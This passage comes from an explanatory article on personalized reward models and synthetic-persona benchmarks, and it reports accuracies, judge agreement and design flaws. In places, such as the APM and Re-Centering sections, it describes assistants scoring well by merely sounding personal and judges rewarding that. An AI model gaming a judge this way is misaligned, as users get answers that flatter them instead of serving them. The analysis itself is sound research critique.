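The new score always lies between 0 and 1. If an answer's reward is 2 points higher than its rivals' for one user and 20 points higher for another, the new scores are 0.88 and almost 1, so one user's reward can no longer be far larger than the other's. In simulated navigation, the change raised the share of tasks the policy completed.

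A developer can also use the distribution over codes to choose which comparisons to ask a user for, picking those that would most reduce the encoder's uncertainty about her. In the example with brevity and warmth, the developer would ask her to compare the short, warm answer with the long, cold one, since another pair like the first five would add little. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way worked as well as choosing them at random, with half as many questions. Poddar and colleagues did not test the method with language models.

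Group Preference Optimization (GPO) also reads past choices in one pass. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) designed it to predict how groups of people answer survey questions, and Ryan and colleagues adapted it to individual users. A language model turns each past comparison into a vector, and a small transformer reads these vectors along with the recorded choices and predicts the choice on a new pair. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the past comparisons. In this adaptation, the model predicts which of two new answers the user would choose instead of scoring each one, so a developer would have to turn its predictions into scores before using it for training.

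### A starting point learned for quick fitting

Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai and colleagues published in January 2026, returns to weights over base rewards and concentrates on the starting value *w*<sub>0</sub>. It is based on meta-learning, in which a model practises adapting to many small tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Here each training user is a task:

1. Divide the user's comparisons into a small set for fitting (10%) and a larger set for checking (90%).
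2. Start from *w*<sub>0</sub> and take one gradient step on the fitting set, which gives the user's weights *w<sub>u</sub>*.
3. Measure the loss of *w<sub>u</sub>* on the checking set.
4. Adjust *w*<sub>0</sub> and the base rewards so that this loss falls, then continue with other users.

The system therefore learns a starting point from which one step is enough to help, instead of the weights that suit most people without any fitting. For a new user, it repeats only the second step, with all the comparisons she has supplied:

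$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla L_u(w_0)$$

Suppose *w*<sub>0</sub> is (0.2, 0.8) in the example with brevity and warmth, and the step size α is 0.2. The model initially gives each of Ruta's five choices a probability of 35%, and one step moves the weights to (0.85, 0.15). The weights still sum to 1.0, so the model still gives a 73% probability that she prefers the short, warm answer. The learned starting point serves the same purpose as the prior in the earlier table. Stopping after one step also keeps the weights from growing without limit, even though the loss has no penalty for large weights.

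Cai and colleagues also give more influence to training users whose judgments the model predicts badly. If a user's loss on the checking set is *L*, the method multiplies it by σ((*L* − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss of the users in the batch and γ is 0.5. The factor is 0.73 for a loss 0.5 above the median and 0.27 for a loss 0.5 below it. This should help people with unusual tastes, but it will also give more influence to people who click carelessly, because both groups have high losses.

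In tests with new users from PRISM, the complete method's average accuracy was 64.9%. Replacing the learned starting point with separate training for each user lowered it to 63.1%, while removing the extra influence of hard-to-predict users lowered it to 64.5%. For the worst-predicted tenth of new users, the complete method reached only 37.9%, well below chance. Part of that shortfall comes from selection, since each person supplied few test comparisons and some of the worst tenth were unlucky. Even so, the average is clearly a poor guide to how well the model works for any one person.

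### PersonalRewardBench and the pooled alternative

Constructed users disagree as sharply as their designer wants, so the stronger test is on real people. PersonalRewardBench has 854 of them: 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants. After leaving out people with fewer than five comparisons, Ryan and colleagues filtered the remaining data in two steps:

- GPT-4o-mini removed questions on which reasonable people would not disagree about the answer, such as a request to sort a list of numbers. Its decisions matched 83% of the researchers' own labels in a test.
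- Five language models judged every remaining pair, in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which all of them agreed.

The filters and the five-comparison minimum together removed 96% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, leaving 1,338 out of 33,000, and about three quarters of the PRISM comparisons, leaving 16,705 out of 68,371. The last filter was meant to remove pairs in which one answer was plainly bad and choices that users had made by mistake. It could also remove choices that reflected a real but rare taste, if every judge preferred the answer that the user rejected.

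The benchmark is therefore difficult by design. General judges disagree on the pairs that remain, so a score of 60% on them is compatible with much higher agreement on everyday questions. Ryan and colleagues used half of the users for the final test: 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. These are the accuracies with two sizes of Llama model:

| | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
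|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| Global reward model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

The 95% margins of error are 4 to 6 points on Chatbot Arena and under 2 on PRISM, so the ranking of the three personalized methods is mostly uncertain. The global reward model outperforms all three. With a 70B model, it reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, compared with 58.1% and 55.7% for GPO. Rezk and colleagues also found that global reward models outperformed per-user ones.

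Much of this lead probably comes from having more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained the global model on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 44,000 from PRISM. The personalized methods need several comparisons from each person, and the filtered benchmark has only 23 training users from Chatbot Arena and 280 from PRISM. It is very hard to learn from 23 people which features matter to everyone else. The methods also differ in that PAL kept the language model frozen here, while the global model's training adjusted it to each dataset.

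Cai and colleagues made a more even comparison. They gave most of the methods the same features, taken from Skywork-Reward, an open reward model, and trained them on the same users. New PRISM users supplied half of their conversations for fitting, about three each. New users in the Reddit data supplied 50 comparisons each. The table gives accuracy on their remaining comparisons, with 100 comparisons from each training user in the Reddit data:

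| | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same features | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | 65.2% | 69.6% |

When the data is equalized, GPO and VPL perform about as well as the global model, so the large gaps on PersonalRewardBench do not show that these designs are inherently worse. However, neither clearly benefits from information about who the user is. *LoRe* reports better adaptation to new users than its competitors, but in this test its method does worse than the global model on PRISM and slightly better on Reddit, where each person supplied more comparisons.

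Meta Reward Modeling scores higher than the global model on both datasets, by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit when both use the same features. Its main results use newer features that the competing methods did not have, and Cai and colleagues mark only those results as statistically significant.

Another of their experiments suggests that little of the accuracy comes from personalization. When they varied the number of base rewards, two did only slightly better than one, and adding more made no noticeable difference. A model with one base reward can hardly be personalized, because any positive weight rescales all the scores without changing their order. It would rank answers for Ruta exactly as it does for everyone else.

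## Benchmarks built on synthetic personas

The reward models in the previous section did best on users that researchers had invented. VPL, for example, predicted every disputed choice by two invented users with different tastes in pets, but on PRISM it did no better than a global reward model. Researchers still invent users because PRISM participants aren't available to rate each new assistant's answers. Guo and colleagues add that real users' profiles and conversations are highly private.

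Most such benchmarks start from a synthetic persona, a description of an invented person. A benchmark's value depends mostly on how that person's preferences are chosen.

### How PERSONA makes a user and a preference

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, invented 1,586 Americans and gave each of them 200 comparisons. They worked in five steps:

1. **Sample a person.** They drew attributes such as age, job and income from US Census Bureau files that hold the survey answers of real individuals. GPT-4 removed combinations that contradicted themselves, about 8.5% of the total.
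2. **Fill the gaps.** Census files contain nothing about character. Castricato and colleagues drew personality scores from published statistics and quirks from a hand-made list, and GPT-4 wrote open-ended parts such as lifestyle.
3. **Choose questions.** They kept 3,868 of 8,011 PRISM prompts, mainly those that GPT-4 considered likely to divide opinion. They paired prompts with personas at random, so that a model could not guess a persona's views from the topics it asked about.
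4. **Write two answers.** GPT-4 answered the question without seeing the persona. Then it read the persona, criticized its own answer from that person's point of view and rewrote it.
5. **Record the preference.** The persona counts as preferring the rewritten answer every time.

One published persona is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who votes Democrat, gardens, and gestures while speaking. Another is a ten-year-old who hums when she concentrates. No real person made any of the 317,200 choices in the dataset. To check the assumption in the last step, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 play each persona and choose between the two answers, and it chose the rewrite 96% of the time.

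### One model in every role

GPT-4 wrote part of the persona, both answers, and the verdict. Suppose it received Ruta's age, job and town, and her question about magnesium and leg cramps. It might assume that a chemistry teacher would enjoy hearing how magnesium ions act on muscle, and rewrite the answer to explain that. Playing Ruta, it would then judge that the answer about ions suits a chemistry teacher, even though the real Ruta only wanted to know whether the evidence was any good.

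In the notation of the first section, let *R̂* be GPT-4's idea of what the persona values. It turns a generic answer *y* into a rewrite *y*′ that it expects the persona to value more, and the check then asks whether

$$\hat R(y') > \hat R(y)$$

This evaluation does not use *R<sub>u</sub>*, the function that describes what a real user values. A 96% result means that GPT-4 applies its own representation of a persona consistently, and the result would be just as high if that representation were wrong.

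A simpler problem is that every rewrite prompt describes the persona as someone who "prefers short answers" and requires the new version to have fewer tokens than the old one. If GPT-4 followed this instruction, always picking the shorter answer would get every comparison right without any information about the persona. Anyone who trains a reward model on this dataset should first measure how well length alone predicts the choices.

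Adding a second model as judge helps less than it seems to. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) starts from real people's online posts, a better source than synthetic personas, but language models still score the answers. When a judge from a different model family rescored them, it ranked the assistants almost identically (rank correlation 0.945). That rules out a quirk of one judge, but both judges could still share a cliché about chemistry teachers that they learned from similar training text.

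*Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which had a judge vote 32 times on each pair of answers, warns that high self-consistency does not imply that a judge reflects human preferences. Its researchers therefore checked the judge they used for evaluation against two human annotators on 50 comparisons per task. Both annotators were among the paper's authors and were judging general quality, so this check would not show whether a judge can stand in for a particular user.

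### People playing the same part

Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people and showed each one a single persona, with four people for each of 20 personas. Participants chose between two answers to each of ten questions, and the researchers took the majority verdict of three of the four people assigned to each persona.

Participants were instructed to choose as the person described, who "may or may not actually exist", would choose, not by their own preferences. Agreement between GPT-4 and the participants mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper is inconsistent about which model did best, since another passage puts Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4.

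These figures show that people and language models draw similar conclusions from the same description. If four participants and GPT-4 all decide that a chemistry teacher would want to hear about ions, they agree perfectly, but all five are wrong about Ruta. To test accuracy, participants would need to choose for themselves, with their own profiles as the personas. The next section covers tests against real users' choices.

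Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that role-played feedback may differ from real preferences, and that an American population may be unusually easy for GPT-4 to play. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of experiments with synthetic personas, found that they mostly failed to reflect real demographics and interactions with users. It offers a checklist for reporting how researchers made their personas.

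### Users mixed from ten reward models

An invented user doesn't need a description at all. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, took ten existing reward models and defined each user as a weighted average of their scores:

$$R_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

The formula has the same form as the per-user reward models described earlier, but with randomly drawn weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1. For each of 10,402 prompts, the users judge eight answers, each written by a different strong model. Since the formula gives a user's exact score for any answer, researchers can measure precisely how much personalization improves an assistant's score.

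One parameter, α, controls how the random draw spreads the weights. A large α gives every user roughly equal weights, so all users have nearly the same taste. With α = 0.05, the value in the main experiments, the squares of a user's ten weights add up to 0.7 on average, about what they would if one model had 82% of the weight and another had 18%. Most of these users' preferences therefore come mainly from one reward model.

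Simulated users made by mixing ten reward models disagree more than users made from personas. Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 mixed users with 1,000 persona users, which they made by prompting a single reward model with different personas. The most popular answer won a majority of the mixed users on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% for the persona users. At least five of the eight answers were some user's favourite on about 60% of prompts for the mixed users and about 30% for the persona users. Some of this difference may come from using ten reward models instead of one.

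The mixture also can't simulate a user who prefers answer *B* to answer *A* if all ten reward models score *A* higher, because every weighted average of their scores will favor *A* too. Zollo and colleagues chose the ten because they did well on a general benchmark of answer quality, so each resembles a global reward model. If all ten gave higher scores to answers with headings and lists on some question, no simulated user could share Ruta's dislike of that formatting. The simulated users' tastes differ because the reward models differ, and the reward models may not differ in the ways people do.

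Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated population with real people on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions. A score of 1 would mean that the simulated and real answers had identical distributions. The population scored 0.839 for the United States as a whole, 0.833 for Black Americans and 0.832 for White Americans. For the last two groups, ada, an early and small OpenAI model, scored 0.823 and 0.817. The test compares whole populations, so a good score does not mean that any individual simulated user resembles a real person. The researchers say they do not claim to depict human behaviour faithfully, and offer the simulated users as a testing ground for methods.

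A model's score can also rise when it receives false information about the user. In one experiment, they showed a small Llama model examples related to each user's preferences and measured how much that user liked its new answer. Examples of favourite answers helped most. But even when the examples were the user's least-liked answers, falsely labelled as favourites, the model scored higher than with no examples. All the example answers came from stronger models, and the small model improved by imitating them.

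### Removing the reward for sounding personal

A language-model judge can make the same confusion worse. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. A judge then rated the answers to 100 prompts from 1 to 10:

| Assistant | Overall quality | Personalization, no profile given to judge | Personalization, judge given a random profile | Balanced style score |
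|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 5.52 |
| Told to act as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| Told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 5.40 |

When the judge had no user profile, answers that pretended to know the user raised the personalization rating from 1.90 to 8.89, while the quality rating fell. This comparison is extreme because a judge without a profile can only tell whether an answer sounds personal. With a profile, the personalization rating rose only from 4.87 to 5.48, and warmth alone had a slightly larger effect. The last row shows the opposite confusion, in which a weaker model gets a lower personalization rating although neither model knew anything about the user.

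The last column uses the idea behind APM, short for Arbitrary Preference Mapping. Spohn and colleagues first split style into ten principles, such as "persuasive" or "casual", and have the judge score each one separately. Each user also has an attribute that appears in how they write, such as enthusiasm. A random table *C* then decides which attribute goes with which preference. In one run, enthusiastic users may like persuasive answers, and in the next they may dislike them. In symbols:

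$$p_u = C a_u, \qquad r(u,y) = \sum_j p_{u,j}\,J_j(y)$$

Here *a<sub>u</sub>* lists the user's attributes, *p<sub>u,j</sub>* is how much the user likes or dislikes principle *j*, and *J<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) is the judge's score for how closely the answer *y* follows that principle.

Suppose an assistant ignores the user and always writes an answer that the judge gives 8 for persuasiveness. In runs where the user likes persuasion, the answer earns +8, and in runs where the user dislikes it, −8. The average is 0. A judge with a weakness for persuasive prose might give it 10, and the average would still be 0. The general argument is equally short. The random table is independent of the user's attributes and of an answer that ignores the user, so

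$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}[a_{u,i}\,J_j(y)] = 0$$

because every entry of *C* averages zero. An assistant can beat zero only by varying its answers with the user. If it wrote an answer scoring 8 for users who like persuasion and one scoring 3 for those who dislike it, it would average (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5.

The table's last column applies the same argument to a scale from 1 to 10. For half of the ratings, chosen at random, Spohn and colleagues replaced the score *s* with 11 − *s*. An assistant that ignores the user then averages 5.5, however high or low the judge's original scores were, and all four assistants scored within about 2% of that midpoint.

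In the full benchmark, an assistant is given two prompts that another model has rewritten in the user's style. It can learn the current mapping from the scores of 4,000 training users and is tested on 1,000 new users. The most successful method used a classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from the prompts, then added a style instruction to match. With Qwen3.5-27B, the personalized answers beat unpersonalized ones 64% of the time, excluding ties. Supplying the user's true preference raised this to 74%, so most of the remaining difficulty was in identifying the preference. Showing the model the choices of similar users gave a win rate of only about 54%. The classifier's instructions also lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on a test of truthfulness and by 14.1 on a test of age bias.

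The guarantee covers only assistants that ignore the user. Once an assistant adapts, its score depends on whether the judge assesses persuasiveness as a person would. An arbitrary mapping also removes regularities that may exist among real users. If people who write tersely tend to want terse answers, an assistant that assumes so would serve them well but get no credit for it on APM. APM therefore measures whether a method can learn a link between behaviour and preference from feedback, not whether it satisfies real people.

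### Does the score predict the trained assistant?

Even a well-built benchmark is of little use if the reward models it ranks highest do not produce the best assistants. *Personalized RewardBench* directly tests whether they do. Ma and colleagues took questions, user histories and personal criteria from the existing dataset LaMP-QA, so these users are less synthetic than the others in this section. But Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each question, and the users never chose between them.

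Ma and colleagues took six reward models and used each of them in two ways with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small assistant. In best-of-*n*, the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. In the other test, it supplied the reward for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger model then scored the resulting answers against the users' criteria. These are the ranks of the six reward models, with the benchmark accuracy averaged over its three subject areas:

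| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-*n* answers | Answers after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well two such rankings match. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* for the number of models:

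$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For best-of-*n*, the squared differences add up to 26, which gives 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. Ma and colleagues compared this with the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, the older benchmark of real users' choices:

| Benchmark | Best-of-*n* | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena part | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM part | 0.09 | 0.14 |
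| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark does better, but 0.26 and 0.37 are weak correlations. With only six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these do not account for the small number of models. The result also depends heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which was the least accurate on the benchmark but produced the second-best answers both times. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90.

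The design of the comparison also favours the new benchmark. The new benchmark's pairs and the final scores come from the same personal criteria, whereas PersonalRewardBench records what people chose. A reward model that predicts real choices well could rank low in this test if the criteria missed what those people cared about.

The six reward models also received no information about the users, either on the benchmark or while guiding the assistant. The result therefore reflects how well general reward models happen to match personal criteria, which they do fairly often. Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended answer 72–76% of the time without a profile. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal criteria overlap with what most people want. Some rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, averaging 4.3–4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9–5.0 for the chosen ones.

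Gemini scored 98–99% when its prompt included the criteria. Ma and colleagues treat this as evidence that the pairs are clear, and their human ratings support this reading. But Gemini also wrote the answers from the same criteria, so its high score is partly circular, as in PERSONA.

### Longer descriptions

Other work tries to make the personas richer. *DeepPersona* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree of about 8,500 human attributes extracted from chat data. The system draws basic facts such as age and occupation from tables, because a language model choosing them defaults to common types. It then adds attributes one at a time, including some that have little to do with the rest, and a language model fills in each one to fit the description so far.

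GPT-4o counted an average of 51 attributes per persona, compared with 39 for the best earlier method, and rated the new personas as more distinctive. The simulated populations' answers to the World Values Survey also came 31.7% closer to those of real populations. This survey comparison is a better check than a model's rating, but like the OpinionQA comparison, it measures accuracy for populations, not individuals. More detail may even make simulations less accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites experiments in which simulated populations diverged further from real results as the model generated more attributes.

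### Tests that do not need a lifelike user

Synthetic users are most useful when it doesn't matter whether they resemble real people. In debugging, a developer gives a synthetic user a preference and checks whether the system finds it. In the harder test of PLUS, the summarizing method described earlier, a reward model given the synthetic users' true preferences did clearly better than one given the summaries, and the gap shows how much the summaries missed. Nobody could calculate this gap for PRISM participants, because their true preferences are unknown.

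Synthetic personas also suit controlled comparisons, because a researcher can change one part of a system and keep the users fixed. Castricato and colleagues found that every model they tested personalized its answers best when it first summarized the parts of the persona relevant to the question. This finding is about how models use a description, so it could hold even if the description fitted no real person. Rankings of methods transfer less reliably to real users, as VPL's results on invented and real users show.

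Simulated users can also try out a product before real ones do. In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested each of several applications with 50 personas. Personas of salon professionals gave lower ratings to a chatbot that recommended beauty products because they wanted ingredient details and professional supplies. A developer can check whether the catalogue lacks these without trusting the ratings. The study's human evaluation measured only whether each simulated user stayed in character, and Liu and colleagues regard studies with real users as more reliable. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a fully synthetic test of judges of personalization, also warns against using its results to certify a judge for deployment.

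Ruta's developer could use the same approach to study her hurried approval of the letter with the wrong date. The developer could invent a user who wants to hear about mistakes, then add careless choices to that user's record one at a time, retraining the reward model after each. This would show how many careless choices it takes before the model scores praise above a correction. The developer would still need to learn from the real Ruta how often she makes such choices.

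## How often simulated users agree with the real person

Researchers test a simulation's accuracy by comparing its predictions with choices that real people made and that the simulation hasn't seen. Published agreement figures range from barely above chance to 97%. Much of the spread comes from which questions the researchers kept and whose judgment they counted as correct.

### What a short description can predict

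Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models a short description of a real person, mostly demographic facts, and asked them to choose between two options. They used four datasets, and guessing would score 50% on each:

| Data | What the judge had to predict | GPT-4 | No description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two texts the person wrote | 94.6% | – |
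| PRISM | Which chatbot answer the person rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | How the person answered a survey question | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | Which of two essays about a news story the person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |

Only the PRISM row covers judgments of an assistant's answers. The Reddit result is so high because the texts often reveal details about the person. For example, someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school is probably in their late forties. Dong and colleagues compare the Reddit task to checking whether one text follows from another, and doubt that it measures personalization.

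One proposed explanation for the low scores elsewhere is persona sparsity, meaning that the description often contains nothing relevant to the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor gives little idea of what they like to drink. A more capable model can't solve this problem. Suppose that 60% of the people who fit Ruta's age, job and country want a one-sentence answer about kettles, and the rest want a table. A judge that knows only those three facts does best by always predicting the one-sentence answer, which will be right 60% of the time.

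On PRISM, the description hardly affected how often GPT-4 agreed with participants. The rate was 72.7% whether the description contained nine demographic facts or only the participant's religion. The scores without a description, in the table's last column, are about four points lower. The paper attributes that column to another model, Command R+, while the scores printed beside it match GPT-4's, so some of the apparent gain from a description may be a difference between models. Either way, a judge given no description agrees with participants almost as often, because one of the two answers is often simply better.

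### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Dong and colleagues treated a verdict as confident if the model rated its certainty above about 80 out of 100. GPT-4 was much more accurate when it was confident, but it rarely was:

| | Confident verdicts | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 120 of 991 (12%) | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 (16%) | 80% | 60% |
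| Empathic Conversations | 4 of 506 (1%) | 100% | 59% |

The paper reports 90.8% for the confident PRISM verdicts, but its own count of 108 correct out of 120 gives 90.0%. The difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 5 points with so few cases.

The same confidence threshold gives different results for different models. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5's confidence met the threshold for 97% of its verdicts, and 57% of those were right, a slightly lower share than among the rest. Command R+'s confidence met it for two verdicts out of 3,015. A developer would therefore have to choose a threshold for each model by checking it against real users' choices.

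When GPT-4 knew only a PRISM participant's religion, it was still confident about 92 pairs of answers and right on 88% of them. Religion can explain few of those choices, and Dong and colleagues think the two answers often differed so much in quality that the better one was obvious without a description of the user. A developer who kept only confident verdicts on such data would get accurate labels, but a global reward model could also have supplied most of them. The discarded uncertain pairs would include many on which reasonable users differ.

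Results on OpinionQA are more encouraging, because GPT-4's certainty did depend on how much the description revealed. Survey options don't differ in quality, so a judge has to rely on what it knows about the person. When Dong and colleagues cut the description down to the person's religion, GPT-4's confident verdicts fell from 480 to 10. With education, location and ethnicity, it was confident in 239 verdicts, and 83% of those were right.

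### Why PRISM gives both 72% and 54%

PersonalRewardBench also uses PRISM, but the scores on it are far lower. Ryan and colleagues used Dong and colleagues' prompt with Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with participants 53.9% of the time. Dong and colleagues had measured 72.2% with the slightly older Llama 3 70B. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did not close the gap, reaching 56.5% on the benchmark's PRISM part without user information and 57.8% with SynthesizeMe.

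The main difference is probably in how the researchers selected the pairs:

| | Dong and colleagues | Ryan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the conversation | First turn only | All turns |
| Near-ties in the user's ratings | Removed | Removed |
| Refusals to answer | Removed | Removed if a model considered the refusal inappropriate |
| Questions with one correct answer | Kept | Removed |
| Pairs on which five model judges agreed | Kept | Removed |

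The last filter has the most direct effect, because it removes the pairs on which judges and users are most likely to agree. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the five judges, so its score comes from a set that excludes every pair on which it had agreed with the other four.

Filtering out easy pairs can lower a judge's measured agreement even when the judge and the users stay the same. Suppose a judge matches users on 78% of 750 easy pairs and 54% of 250 hard ones, for an overall agreement of 72%. If a filter removes the easy pairs, the judge's agreement falls to 54%.

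Both figures can therefore be right. The higher one estimates how often a judge picks the answer a user prefers when the answers come from models of varying quality, and the lower one estimates the same thing when the better answer is a matter of taste. The lower figure is probably the better guide for training Ruta's assistant, because the judge would compare answers from the same assistant, which would differ less in quality. On the harder pairs behind the lower figure, demographic facts did not help Llama 3.3 70B at all.

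### Agreement with other people's guesses

Researchers often check a simulated user against other people, who read the user's description and guess what that user would like. Dong and colleagues tested how accurate such guesses are by showing 30 Americans descriptions of OpinionQA respondents and having three of these participants predict each of 300 answers. The majority prediction was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Individual participants were right 59.6% of the time, and two participants agreed with each other only about 60% of the time.

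When GPT-4 was confident, it was right on 38 of 48 answers (79%), while confident human majorities were right on 30 of 42 (71%). These samples are too small to establish an 8-point difference, although Dong and colleagues conclude that the model surpasses people on such cases. The overall result is firmer, and it means that a simulation can match human guessers and still get more than a third of the answers wrong.

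High agreement with third parties is therefore weak evidence of agreement with the user. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment and Multi-Perspective Reasoning*, a model judge matched the majority of nine computer science students in 90% of cases, but the students were choosing the answer that better suited someone else's profile. Ma and colleagues report 97.5% agreement between their judge and human annotators, but both were scoring the benchmark's constructed pairs against written criteria. The check of PERSONA's invented users, described in the previous section, also relied on people playing a role.

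### Judges that overrate personalized answers

The last part of *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* shows that third parties can still reveal faults in a judge. Five models each answered prompts twice, once with no information about the user and once with the user attributes that human annotators had considered relevant. Three annotators saw the two answers side by side in random order. For each attribute, they rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized answer), with 3 as neutral.

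The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. This figure includes ties, so it does not mean that personalization made most of those answers worse. Their average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalization. The same five models then acted as judges:

| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with the average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
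| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every judge overrated personalization. Llama's ratings correlated most strongly with the human ratings but were also the most inflated. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every rating would leave it unchanged. But on this scale, an extra point can turn a preference for the generic answer into a preference for the personalized one. An assistant trained with such a judge could learn to personalize answers when people would prefer generic ones.

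The correlations look less poor next to the annotators' agreement with one another, which was also low, at 0.325. If *r* is the correlation between any two annotators, a fourth annotator's ratings would have this correlation with the average of the other three:

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+2r)/3}} = \frac{0.325}{\sqrt{0.55}} \approx 0.44$$

This estimate treats rank correlations as ordinary correlations and assumes that the fourth annotator is as similar to the others as they are to one another. By this estimate, the best judges (0.36 to 0.38) order the answers almost as well as another stranger would.

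Some judges also rewarded answers for merely mentioning the user, even though an answer might open with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue exactly as the generic one did. Several open models rated answers that mentioned an attribute of the user higher than answers that did not. The difference was only 0.03 points for the human annotators and −0.07 for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went too far in the other direction, rating answers that mentioned an attribute 0.39 points lower.

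The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own answers also tended to reward those mentions most when judging. The rank correlation was 0.90, but this is weak evidence because only five models were compared. If the pattern holds, using one model as both assistant and judge would reinforce its tendency to mention attributes. The judge that Spohn and colleagues tested, described in the previous section, had a similar weakness.

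All three annotators were reading another person's attributes. The study therefore shows only that judges rated personalization more highly than three strangers did. The users might have liked some of those answers more than the annotators did, or found the references to their past chats more intrusive.

### Researchers rating their own reports

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had 21 computer science researchers judge literature reports written for them by MyScholarQA, a tool the team built. It infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes actions such as adding a section on metrics, and writes a report that follows the actions the user approves. Each researcher brought five papers and three questions of their own to a 90-minute interview. Thinking aloud, they reviewed their profiles, chose actions, and rated how well the reports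 carried them out.

The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. Balepur and colleagues identified nine common kinds of error from the complaints. For example, profiles used the wrong technical terms or applied a claim about one paper to all of a person's work, proposed actions were too narrow, and reports were too vague. The team's earlier tests, which used synthetic users and a model as judge, had not measured any of these errors.

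They then tested whether language models could predict the complaints. For each kind of error, they matched every output a user disliked with two the same user liked, one chosen at random and one for its similar style. Four models predicted whether the user had been satisfied, given the papers and other material the user had seen, a definition of the error, and six examples.

Always answering "satisfied" would be right about two-thirds of the time in this design but would miss every complaint. None of the four models beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin for any kind of error. Using fewer examples or leaving out the definitions made no difference.

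A judge with a modest ability to predict complaints could still have failed this test, because some errors had little more than 50 test cases. On 50 cases, a judge would need about 40 correct answers (80%) to beat the baseline at the usual 5% level. Balepur and colleagues also corrected for multiple comparisons, which raised that threshold further. They suggest that a reward model trained on more user feedback might succeed where general models did not.

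Some complaints would be hard for any judge to predict, because the papers that the judges read don't show the reasons behind them. Participants rejected certain actions because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out, and they disliked some profile statements that were true but unimportant to them.

An earlier round of the same project shows that testing only with synthetic users can be misleading. In those tests, a model judge preferred personalized actions to generic ones 91–95% of the time, but five real users who tried an early version liked both kinds about equally often, around 60% of the time. All five did prefer the personalized reports to generic ones.

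### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

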